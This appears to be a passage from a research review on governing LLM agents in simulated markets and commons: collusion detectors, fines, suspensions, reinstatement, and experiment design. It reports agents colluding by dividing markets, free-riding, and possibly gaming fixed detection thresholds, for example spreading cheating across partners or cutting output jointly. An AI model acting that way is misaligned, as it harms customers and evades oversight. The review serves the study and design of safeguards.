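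- A firm makes mostly one product.

The Oracle measures dominance with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the HHI is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. The Oracle measures specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), which for two products equals the difference between a firm's two outputs, divided by their sum. Under competition in this market, the HHI is 0.54 and the CV is 0.27. Under full market division, both are 1.

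Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false flags low, but they do not report how often the Oracle flagged competing firms. The second pattern, equal outputs, could produce false flags in other markets, because two competing firms with equal costs would also settle on equal outputs.

A second program, the *Controller*, carries out the sanctions after checking that the manifest allows the change from the firm's current status and that any waiting period has passed. Because the two programs are separate, a faulty Oracle can trigger only the sanctions in the manifest. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the conduct the institution monitors, the steps to recovery and the other firm's status.

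### One firm's route through the graph

| Status | Effect on the firm | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None, since the firm is in good standing | To Warning, after the Oracle opens a case |
| Warning | A notice, but no cost | Back to Active when the warning expires, or to Fined if the problem continues |
| Fined | Loses 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, and at least 200 each time | Back to Active after a clean period or through a credit, or to Suspended |
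| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, for example five rounds | Back to Active when the time is up |
| Credited | Briefly has the status of a rehabilitated firm | Back to Active, or to Warning if the problem returns |

Suppose the two firms divide the market completely. The Oracle opens a case, and Firm 1 moves from Active to Warning. In one published example, a firm under review in round 5 would stay under review until round 11 unless it recovered or the problem continued.

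If the division continues, Firm 1 pays a fine of 630 and keeps 1,170 of that round's profit, which is less than it would earn by competing. A second fine takes 1,350, and a third takes the full 1,800. The Controller can then suspend Firm 1, but only after the evidence of coordination has lasted a required number of rounds.

That restraint is sensible because suspending one of only two firms gives the other a monopoly. Firm 2 could then earn 3,025 per round and would charge 77.5 for A and 72.5 for B. Customers would pay more during the suspension than they did during the collusion.

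Firm 1 can avoid this by returning to competitive quantities. It earns one credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery. After one more round, it can use that credit to lower its fine by one level, for example from 100% to 75%. It can hold at most three credits, which decay over ten rounds. The graph also allows a firm to return directly from Fined to Active after a clean period.

Relief from fines also requires an HHI of 0.65 or less, which is fairly lenient because the leading firm can still have about 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% under competition. But a firm cannot always meet this limit alone. If Firm 1 starts making B again while Firm 2 still makes no A, Firm 1 remains the only seller of A, so the HHI for A stays at 1 and the average for the two products cannot fall below 0.75. Firm 1 would fail the test because of its rival's decision. A platform should base reinstatement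 on something the sanctioned agent controls, such as how it divides its own output.

### How likely detection has to be

The fines are a percentage of profit, so the designer does not need to know a firm's size to set them. What matters is the share of its profit that comes from colluding. In the basic deterrence condition, the sanction is now the fine rate multiplied by the profit, which gives

detection probability × fine rate ≥ (collusive profit − competitive profit) / collusive profit

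The figures in this example are invented. A firm earns 800 per round by colluding and 650 by competing, so 150 of its 800 profit, or 18.75%, comes from collusion.

| Fine rate | Fine on a profit of 800 | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 280 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 600 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 800 | 0.19 |

The first fine deters this firm only if the platform detects collusion in more than half of all rounds, while the second deters it at a detection rate of one round in four. The thresholds are similar for full market division in the experiment's own market (0.56, 0.26 and 0.20), because collusion there accounts for about 20% of profit. The illustration leaves out false flags, which would raise all of these thresholds.

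The minimum fine of 200 makes no difference here because, at the 35% rate, it raises the fine only for firms that earn less than 571 in a round. A firm that earns less than 200 would pay more than its whole profit, whatever the percentage rate.

The firms in the experiment could not easily do this calculation. The published notice for a firm under review mentions financial penalties and suspension, but not the rates. A firm learned its rate only after it was fined. The paper also does not give the Oracle's detection probability, so nobody can check from its results whether the deterrence condition held.

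### The experiment and its results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompt contained a prohibition on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, and a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, the firms were subject to the governance graph and received its notices.

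The experiments used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model ran both firms in three configurations, and different models competed in the other three. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 per configuration. All three are smaller, cheaper models from 2025, and more capable models may react differently.

The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4. It depends on how far the HHI and CV exceed their competitive levels:

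| Tier | Excess over the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | None |
| 1, mild | Any smaller excess |
| 2, moderate | CV more than 25% higher, or HHI more than 15% higher |
| 3, strong | CV more than 75% higher, or HHI more than 50% higher, or CV more than 50% and HHI more than 30% higher |
| 4, severe | CV more than 150% higher, or HHI more than 80% higher, or CV more than 100% and HHI more than 50% higher |

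The written prohibition made little difference, while the governance graph greatly reduced the measured collusion:

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with mild collusion (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
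| Average HHI excess | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average CV excess of the more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The mean tier fell in all six configurations. It fell the most when GPT-5 Mini competed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3.60 to 1.87. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the written prohibition made the outcome worse, raising the mean tier from 2.93 to 3.60, while the governance graph lowered it to 2.07.

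Comparing individual runs gives extremely small p-values, but runs with the same models and prompts are not fully independent. Treating each configuration as a single observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six observations. The effect is probably real for these three models in this market, but the evidence is much weaker for other models.

The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 governed runs. At least one of these measures occurred in 81 runs, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them.

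These counts suggest that the scheme mostly corrected firms after they had started to divide the market. If the threat alone had deterred them, the institution would have imposed few sanctions, unless it was mostly sanctioning firms flagged by mistake.

### What the collusion tiers miss

The HHI and CV measure how firms divide their output. They do not measure how much the firms produce in total or what customers pay, so a tier can be a poor guide to harm. The following calculations for this market show how far the two can diverge, assuming that both firms behave alike:

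| Conduct | Units of own cheaper product | Units of the other product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Full market division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Specialisation with high output | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Joint cut in output with competitive shares | 38.2 | 21.8 | 70 | 1,582 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near the split of 80 and 5, which counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than they would under competition. In the last row, the firms reduce their total output without changing their market shares. Customers pay the same price as under full market division, but the tier is 0. The Oracle's signals for synchronised or unusually similar output might detect such a cartel, but the experiment's main outcome measure would miss it.

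The profit figures also raise doubts about how much the ungoverned firms gained from specialising. The paper reports an average "profit excess" of 26.63 for them. This matches the result of dividing their total profit over a whole run (79,829) by both firms' combined competitive profit for a single round (2,889), then subtracting one. The ungoverned firms therefore earned as much in a whole run as competing firms would in 27.6 rounds. A run lasted at least 25 rounds, since one published notice dates from round 25, and Lin and colleagues used 50. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms earned less than they would have by competing.

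Under the governance graph, total profit fell by another 13,014 per run. There were fewer than five fines per run, so even at 1,800 each they would explain only about 8,500 of this. The firms must also have earned less from their sales. Customers may have paid lower prices, but firms that diversify also make more units of the product that costs them more, which would reduce profit too. The paper does not report average prices, which would show whether customers paid less.

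*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to inferring collusion from outcomes. It defines collusion by how firms would react to each other. Two firms charging a high price are a cartel only if each would respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Researchers could apply this test to the Cournot market by making Firm 1 sell 20 units of B for a few rounds and observing whether Firm 2 retaliates by producing A. The Oracle observes only what the firms actually do, so it cannot distinguish a cartel from two firms that independently stick to their cheaper product.

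### Which part of the scheme worked?

The experiment tested together the governance graph's surveillance, notices, fines and ways to recover, so it is unclear which of them changed the firms' behaviour.

The notices may explain much of the effect. They told firms to diversify across products, which directly lowers both the CV and the HHI. The same measures help the Oracle detect violations and determine the collusion tier, so a model could improve its score just by following the advice. The average HHI in the governed runs was about 0.63, close to the limit of 0.65 for relief from fines. Firms that diversified only enough to qualify for relief would produce a similar average.

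There is some evidence against this explanation. The written prohibition also listed specialisation as a violation, and it barely affected the results. But the prohibition was a fixed text, while the notices changed each round and gave each firm its status and instructions for what to do next. A fair test would need one condition with notices but no fines and another with fines but no notices.

A firm's penalised status could diverge from the fines it paid, as one published notice shows. In round 25, the notice stated that a firm run by GPT-5 Mini was being penalised at 100% of its profits. The firm's most recent fine was in round 11, when it lost 1,442, so it had kept its penalised status for 14 rounds without paying anything. The notice listed its rival as clear.

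The effect of the restorative paths is even less certain. Firms earned about one credit for every 14 fines, so most governed runs involved no credits, although warnings could still expire and firms could recover without a credit. The experiment did not include a condition in which sanctioned firms could never return, so it cannot show whether the prospect of return improved compliance.

While choosing the scheme's parameters, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did compare versions that differed in how prominent the fines were, when firms could earn credits, how long fine levels lasted and how many credits a firm could hold. The results might answer part of the question, but neither the main text nor the appendices include them.

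The researchers chose the parameters by testing several candidate schemes, eliminating those that did not reduce severe market division, and checking the best ones on a second model. They then fixed the scheme and collected new runs, so the reported results do not reuse data from the search. But they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. The study therefore compares a tuned scheme with one particular text, and a better text might have worked better.

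### Results from other pricing experiments

No one appears to have independently replicated the Cournot experiment. The closest evidence, from markets where firms set prices instead of quantities, is mixed.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines had little effect. Small DeepSeek models ran the firms, and the same model, prompted to act as a "Warden", set the fines. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the firms scored 0.44 without fines and 0.39 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper contrasts this with the larger improvement in the Cournot market.

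The size of the fines may explain much of this contrast. The Warden's fines were generally a few per cent of profit. Without fines, each firm earned 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so about 18% of its profit came from charging higher prices. A firm could therefore pay such a fine and still earn more than it would under competition. In the Cournot market, even the lowest fine rate was 35%.

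*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested warnings and financial penalties separately. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. In one condition, their prompt included a warning that the market was monitored. In another, a hidden regulator reduced their profits when prices stayed above the competitive level. Each firm accumulated a balance of past overcharges, and every round the regulator deducted this balance multiplied by a detection probability that rose with prices. The firms saw only their reduced profit.

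| Condition | Average price | Collusion index (0 = competition, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

These figures are for a prompt that encouraged high prices. Under another prompt, which reminded firms that lower prices increase sales, even without regulation average prices were slightly below the competitive level.

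The hidden penalty worked although Garra found no clear sign in the firms' written plans that they had noticed a regulator. Unannounced fines can therefore change a language model's behaviour, at least when they show up as lower profit immediately and in every round. The deductions averaged less than 5% of profit in the last 50 rounds, which is consistent with the explanation for the Warden's failure because they grew when firms overcharged and shrank as prices fell. With seven runs per condition and one model, the differences between conditions are uncertain.

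Garra also added a third seller that chose random prices around the competitive level. This lowered prices more than the warning or the penalty did. A platform that can attract another competitor may therefore need sanctions less.

The best measure may also depend on the model. Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* compared logging a firm's prices, asking it to revise a price once, and blocking prices outright. Blocking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, while a request for revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three measures. None of these measures is a fine, but the differences suggest that a scheme tuned on three models may not work on a fourth.

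### Larger markets and deliberate evasion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information, and competitors entering or leaving. They want to test three or more firms, direct communication between them, and a wider range of models.

A larger market would also test a central claim of the framework, that a regulator's work would grow only in proportion to the number of agents. Checking every agent and every pair of agents becomes impractical as their number grows, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. A regulator could instead check the governance graph once and then monitor each agent. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) restates this claim for financial regulation but does not test it.

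The claim is plausible for measures such as the HHI, which a program can calculate from each firm's sales. It is less convincing for secret coordination between a few firms in a large market, because the detector may have to compare agents with each other to find it, which brings back the problem of pairs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. They propose searching for such loopholes, including cycles of violation and recovery that cost a firm nothing. The joint cut in output described above may be another, since it leaves the HHI and CV unchanged.

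They also suggest using the institution's decisions to train models, for example by rewarding a model for its profit after fines. This could teach a model to compete, or to collude in ways the Oracle does not detect. Before it was used this way, the detector would have to measure harm to customers much more closely than the HHI and CV do.

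## Testing the scheme on language-model agents

The Cournot experiment left open whether the chance to regain good standing improves an agent's conduct. To find out, a designer has to run a scheme with and without a restorative path on the same agents and change nothing else.

### Five conditions to compare

The example market is a suitable setting, because the designer knows what each violation earns.

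| Condition | Agents receive the rule | What follows a finding | Way back to full rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No | Nothing | Not needed |
| Rule only | Yes | Nothing | Not needed |
| Sanction alone | Yes | Three-round suspension, then half the usual trading limit | None |
| Restorative path | Yes | The same suspension and limit | Return the gain and comply for ten rounds |
| Permanent exclusion | Yes | Removal | None |

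The detector runs in every condition, but in those without a sanction it only records what it finds. Comparing "rule only" with "no rule" shows the effect of the rule's text alone, and adding the suspension shows the effect of enforcement. "Sanction alone" and "restorative path" differ only in whether an agent can regain its full rights.

That one difference can matter in two ways. Agents with a way back may behave better to earn it, but they also trade more because their limits end sooner. A sixth condition can separate these effects by lifting each agent's limit in the same round as that of a counterpart on the restorative path, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. If violations are equally rare in both conditions, having to earn the return did not affect how often agents broke the rules.

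The designer should also randomly flag complying agents at a known rate. In a run with 18 agents and 100 rounds, a rate of 2% produces up to 36 false flags. Since chance alone decides which agents receive them, a later difference between flagged and unflagged agents is an effect of the sanction. The same comparison doesn't work for real violators, because they already differed from the other agents before the platform sanctioned them.

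### Six measures

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Per opportunity, from the full logs | Counting per round, which makes exclusion look like better conduct |
| Repeat violations after return | In the first ten rounds after an agent returns | Including agents whose run ended sooner |
| Wrongful sanctions | Sanctions on complying agents, and the rounds they lost | Relying on the platform's own detector |
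| Time to reinstatement | Median, including agents that never returned | Averaging only the agents that returned |
| Group output | Earnings of all complying agents, including excluded ones | Adding what violators took from others |
| Enforcement cost | Verifier time, fees, human review and lost output | Counting fines, which only move money |

Suppose ten agents each break a rule in 20% of rounds. If the platform excludes five of them, violations fall from an average of two per round to one, even though the remaining agents behave as before. Permanently excluded agents also have no repeat violations, because they can no longer act on the platform. A comparison of exclusion with the restorative path must therefore rely mainly on group output and wrongful sanctions.

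Existing benchmarks cover little of this. Many experiments use GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery or another common resource. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's five standard measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. If a suspension rule were added to GovSim, these measures would show whether the resource survived, but not whether suspended agents broke the rules again.

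### Length, difficulty and number of runs

Testing reinstatement requires long runs. Ye and Steinhardt's fishing runs lasted 15 rounds, but an agent suspended from round 6 to round 8 would not complete ten clean rounds until round 18. A run of a hundred rounds would leave time for several agents to return and perhaps offend again.

The temptation also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. If the fish survive or die out under every condition, the test can't measure the effect of sanctions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tried growth rates from 0.2 to 0.8 and punishment strengths from 2 to 18 in its simulations, and chose values close to the point where cooperation collapses. Sanctions will look more powerful near that point than on an average platform, so a designer should also test the values expected in real use. Group size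 matters too, because in Ye and Steinhardt's lake of 3,000 fish, four agents taking the maximum remove 400 fish in a round, while 20 agents remove 2,000.

Agents in the same run influence each other, so runs are the unit to count. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two conditions needs about

16 / d² runs per condition

where d is the true difference in standard deviations between runs. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per condition, and half a standard deviation takes 64. With eight runs, a test will reliably find only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

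### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence* comes closest to comparing repair with exclusion. In its fishery, one greedy outsider made cooperation collapse and emptied the lake within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent this. Letting a majority vote to send an agent's catch straight back to the lake improved outcomes 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models, with eight random seeds (p < 0.015). Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

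A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a lake starts at its limit of 100 fish, and the number left after each round grows by half, up to that limit. The outsider takes 60 and the others take 20 in total, so 20 remain. If the group returns the 60 at once, 80 fish remain and the lake is full again by the next round. If the group ejects the outsider but lets it keep the catch, the next round starts with 30 fish, and the others must stop fishing for three rounds before the lake is full. If the group returns the fish a round late, the outsider can first take the remaining 30, and the fishery may already have collapsed.

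Immediate restitution repairs the harm and also contains it, because an outsider that never keeps its catch cannot empty the lake, whether or not it learns anything from the vote. The experiment therefore strongly supports undoing harm quickly, but it does not show that the outsider reformed. The result also depends on the platform being able to reverse the harm and on the majority being honest. A platform can return fish or money but not a leaked file, and a dishonest majority could use the same vote to confiscate an honest agent's catch.

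Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. A formal sanction may therefore add less with such models, but conversation works only if the outsider responds to it.

### Eight mechanisms in one marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several kinds of sanction in the same market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Each unit cost 1 to produce, and an agent earned 3 by consuming a unit it needed. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own earnings and told it that it owed the others nothing.

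The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four saboteurs in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151. These were simple programs that always cheated. The table gives the average earnings of an honest agent.

| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
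| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | Software warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Agents can only talk | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator fines agents found guilty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
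| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because it made violations impossible. When both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and it cost nothing. It also withstood six versions of an attack by saboteurs running on a language model. The worst version lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. This supports the earlier advice to regiment a rule where software can do so with little overhead.

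The governance mechanism, adapted from *Institutional AI*, is the most relevant to a restorative scheme. An agent first receives a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then a three-round suspension, and it moves back down after two clean rounds. Under this mechanism, honest agents earned as much with 16 saboteurs as with none, while in the baseline they earned 11% less. Governance also distributed earnings most evenly.

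But a calculating agent could probably exploit these rules. The software reacts when an agent cheats in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds, or cheats the same partner three times in that period. An agent could cheat in a third of its trades without a reaction if it spread the cheating over enough partners. The first fine is also lower than the value of a single stolen unit. The software also reacts to three rounds of low production, so a three-round suspension could trigger the next sanction unless the software ignores suspended rounds.

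The reputation score's formula lets an agent recover from cheating, probably too quickly. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent delivered. One act of cheating lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and 22 honest trades raise it to 0.99, which takes a few rounds at the baseline's volume of trade.

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of costly sanctions to free-riding, with each agent leaving others to pay for punishment. This explanation seems incomplete. Unused sanctions cost nothing, so free-riding alone should leave earnings at the baseline level. But agents already earned far less than that in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived. If punishment caused the whole gap, each agent spent about 0.65 per round on it, since every unit spent destroys four. Agents may instead have earned less because they traded less.

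The complaints are equally puzzling. A victim pays 1 to file, receives 3 if the adjudicator finds the other agent guilty, and pays another 2 if the complaint fails. With a chance of success q, the expected gain is

3q − 1 − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 3

so filing pays when q is above 60%. The adjudicator checked complaints against a public ledger of trades, which should make a genuine complaint very likely to succeed. Agents rarely filed anyway.

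Each condition had only one run, so chance may account for some of these differences. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with basic language-model ones, honest agents' earnings rose by 14%. They suggest that the new saboteurs served as extra trading partners, but the change is also twice governance's lead over the baseline. The simple saboteurs also could not respond to penalties, so the comparison mostly tests containment.

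### Apologies and compensation

A restorative path may ask an offender to apologise or pay compensation. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do afterwards, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the other player receives a penalty of 10.

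The researchers told two agents, both copies of the same model, how the last round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other agent's penalty. The study covers 8,640 such exchanges. The table shows the cases in which one agent had exploited the other and then offered compensation.

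| Model | Offers of compensation | Average amount | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Apologies alone were a poor predictor of how agents behaved. In the first experiment, Mistral apologised even after its opponent had exploited it. When agents knew only the latest outcome, all 30 of these cases ended with both agents defecting, although both had apologised. Claude's behaviour matched its apologies more closely. After exploiting its opponent, it cooperated in 73% of cases when it apologised and 41% when it did not.

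Compensation did not reliably predict mutual cooperation either. Claude and its opponent both cooperated in 21% of cases with compensation, but in 56% of cases with only an apology. The amounts were also too small to compensate the victim fully. A transfer of 5 splits the penalty evenly, but in the standard version the victim needs 8 to be as well off as under mutual cooperation.

These are associations, because the agents chose whether to pay. To measure the effect of compensation, a researcher would have to require it in a random half of cases. Each exchange also ended after one further move, and the compensation did not affect any real score. Still, a platform has good reason to require compensation as repair, give no credit for apologies, and judge future conduct separately. A test should also record how others treat a returning agent, because Mistral's offenders cooperated in 18 of 30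 cases after paying, while their victims cooperated in one.

### How language models punish each other

Some platforms may want agents to impose sanctions themselves, as villagers do in Ostrom's cases. The evidence so far is discouraging. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a public goods game. Each of the four players received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of them. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay one token to remove three from another player.

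This option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in comparable experiments with people, but lowered them by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens with the Qwen models. This may be partly because the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low contributors. The largest model, with 32 billion, punished low contributors more. Revenge doesn't explain the misdirected punishment, since agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others.

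Teo treats these findings as provisional because the targeting changed with the wording of the prompt and the software counted answers it could not parse as zero punishment. Bad targeting also cannot be the whole explanation, because contributions fell slightly even in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Models that reason at length before they answer may contribute less than traditional models. Ng and Shen report that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), gave models the option of costly sanctions in a public goods game. Traditional models contributed 69 to 94% of the maximum, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed 27 to 63% and explicitly argued for free-riding.

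Agents also seem unlikely to write sanctions into their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents running GPT-OSS-120B proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns. In 30 runs across three environments, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish each other, though an automated search for good rules did find such a rule. In the public goods game, groups with the rules from the search scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and low harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own.

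Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions on their own members. This is only partly right, because one of the rules they quote from the deliberating groups is a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The agents avoided sanctions that the punisher has to pay for. They had reason to do so in the public goods game, where an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish others risked being removed. This game was the only environment with an explicit option to pay for punishment, and only ten of the 30 runs used it.

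Separate evidence suggests that agents are reluctant to vote for sanctions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write laws as short Python programs. These laws could penalize or remove a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. A platform should therefore not rely on its participants to adopt the sanctions it needs.

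But sanctions imposed from outside can remain in force after they stop being useful. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the rules from the search still required full contributions and punished anyone who contributed less. Groups under those rules scored 0.477, below the 0.536 of groups that had written their own. A platform should repeat its tests whenever the payoffs in its market change.

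### Cost or signal?

The deterrence calculations treat a sanction as a loss that the agent weighs against its gain. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead models people as if each had a language model in the brain and acted by completing a pattern, in answer to the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" In this theory, a sanction is information that makes one continuation less likely and another more likely, so it influences everyone who hears about it, including people who lose nothing by it.

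The theory is about people, but it may fit language models even better because they complete patterns in text. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and claim that pattern completion explains those effects too. This makes the incentive and pattern-completion accounts hard to tell apart, especially because a language model learns of every penalty through text.

The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work through their cost or through the signal they send. In Garra's experiment, a hidden penalty lowered prices although the firms received no message about it, which supports the cost explanation. A warning that cost the firms nothing also lowered prices, which supports the signal explanation. In Ng and Shen's market, agents passed up complaints that should have been profitable, so they were probably not calculating carefully.

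Teo gave the same costly sanction four different names and measured the average contribution in the final round:

| Parameters | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Teo concludes that agents respond to the sanction's cost rather than its name, because no name consistently raised contributions. But an agent that responds only to cost should contribute the same amount under every name, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model's contributions varied by almost five tokens across names. At three of the four model sizes, agents contributed less when the sanction was called a "fee" than when it was called a "punishment", as the Haifa day-care study might suggest. These differences may be noise. The name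 also appeared in the prompt for agents deciding whom to punish, so it may have changed how much they punished and therefore the cost itself.

A better test would vary the amount of the fine and the wording independently and let software impose the sanction. In the example market, a fine of 17.4 or more deters a calculating agent. The prompt would state the gain, the fine and the probabilities in every condition.

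| Fine | Message to the agent | If the agent calculates costs | If the agent follows signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong disapproval | No change | Fewer violations |
| 10 | Strong disapproval | No change | Fewer violations |
| 30 | Plain entry in the account | Fewer violations | Little change |
| 30 | Strong disapproval | Fewer violations | Fewer violations |

The informative conditions are the fines of 0 and 10 with disapproval and the fine of 30 without it. The researcher could also show some agents a report that another agent was sanctioned under a rule that does not apply to them. A calculating agent would ignore the report, while an agent that follows signals might become more careful.

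The answer would affect how a platform handles reinstatement. If wording matters most, a stern warning may achieve as much as a fine and do less damage after a false flag. A record of past violations in an agent's prompt might also do harm, because the model could take it as a description of its usual behavior. A platform could test this by randomly giving returning agents their record, no record, or a statement that they are in good standing again. Until someone runs such tests, the safest course is to set fines that would deter a calculating agent and to state the expected conduct in each notice.

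### Which models the results cover

| Study | Models | Runs or repetitions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| *Restitution Over Deterrence* | Four families | 8 |
| Ng and Shen | DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 | 10 |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 24 groups of four |
| Niranjani and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 |

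Only the apology study mainly used models from 2026, and it did not include sanctions. The findings on how agents punish each other come from older or smaller models, so they may not hold for current ones. Teo's results, for example, reversed between models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

More capable models may still need sanctions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. Stronger models may also exploit weaknesses that weaker ones miss. Teo's models almost never held back in the last round, even when the prompt announced it, but Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models did. An agent that reasons this way could also exploit a first warning or its last rounds in a market.

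The deterrence calculations may therefore describe stronger models better than weaker ones. Findings that depend on a model's habits, such as which agents it punishes, are the least likely to carry over to other models. Immediate restitution and mediation should carry over best because they don't need the violator's cooperation. Even so, a platform should repeat a short version of its tests whenever a widely used model changes.

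### Comparisons still missing

In the 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a model together with the institution it works in. They distinguish sanctions from what makes them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and stress that they are not asking for more punishment. Their proposed experiments would vary the models, the task, the shared resource, the make-up of the group, the method of enforcement and the "repair pathways". The agenda is still in progress, and the paper reports no results from it.

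No published experiment appears to have tested the same sanction on language-model agents with and without a path to reinstatement, compared suspension with permanent exclusion at the same detection rate, or followed agents after they were wrongly flagged. In experiments with people, some returning members sought revenge and groups tended to exclude them again, but nobody seems to have looked for either pattern in software agents.

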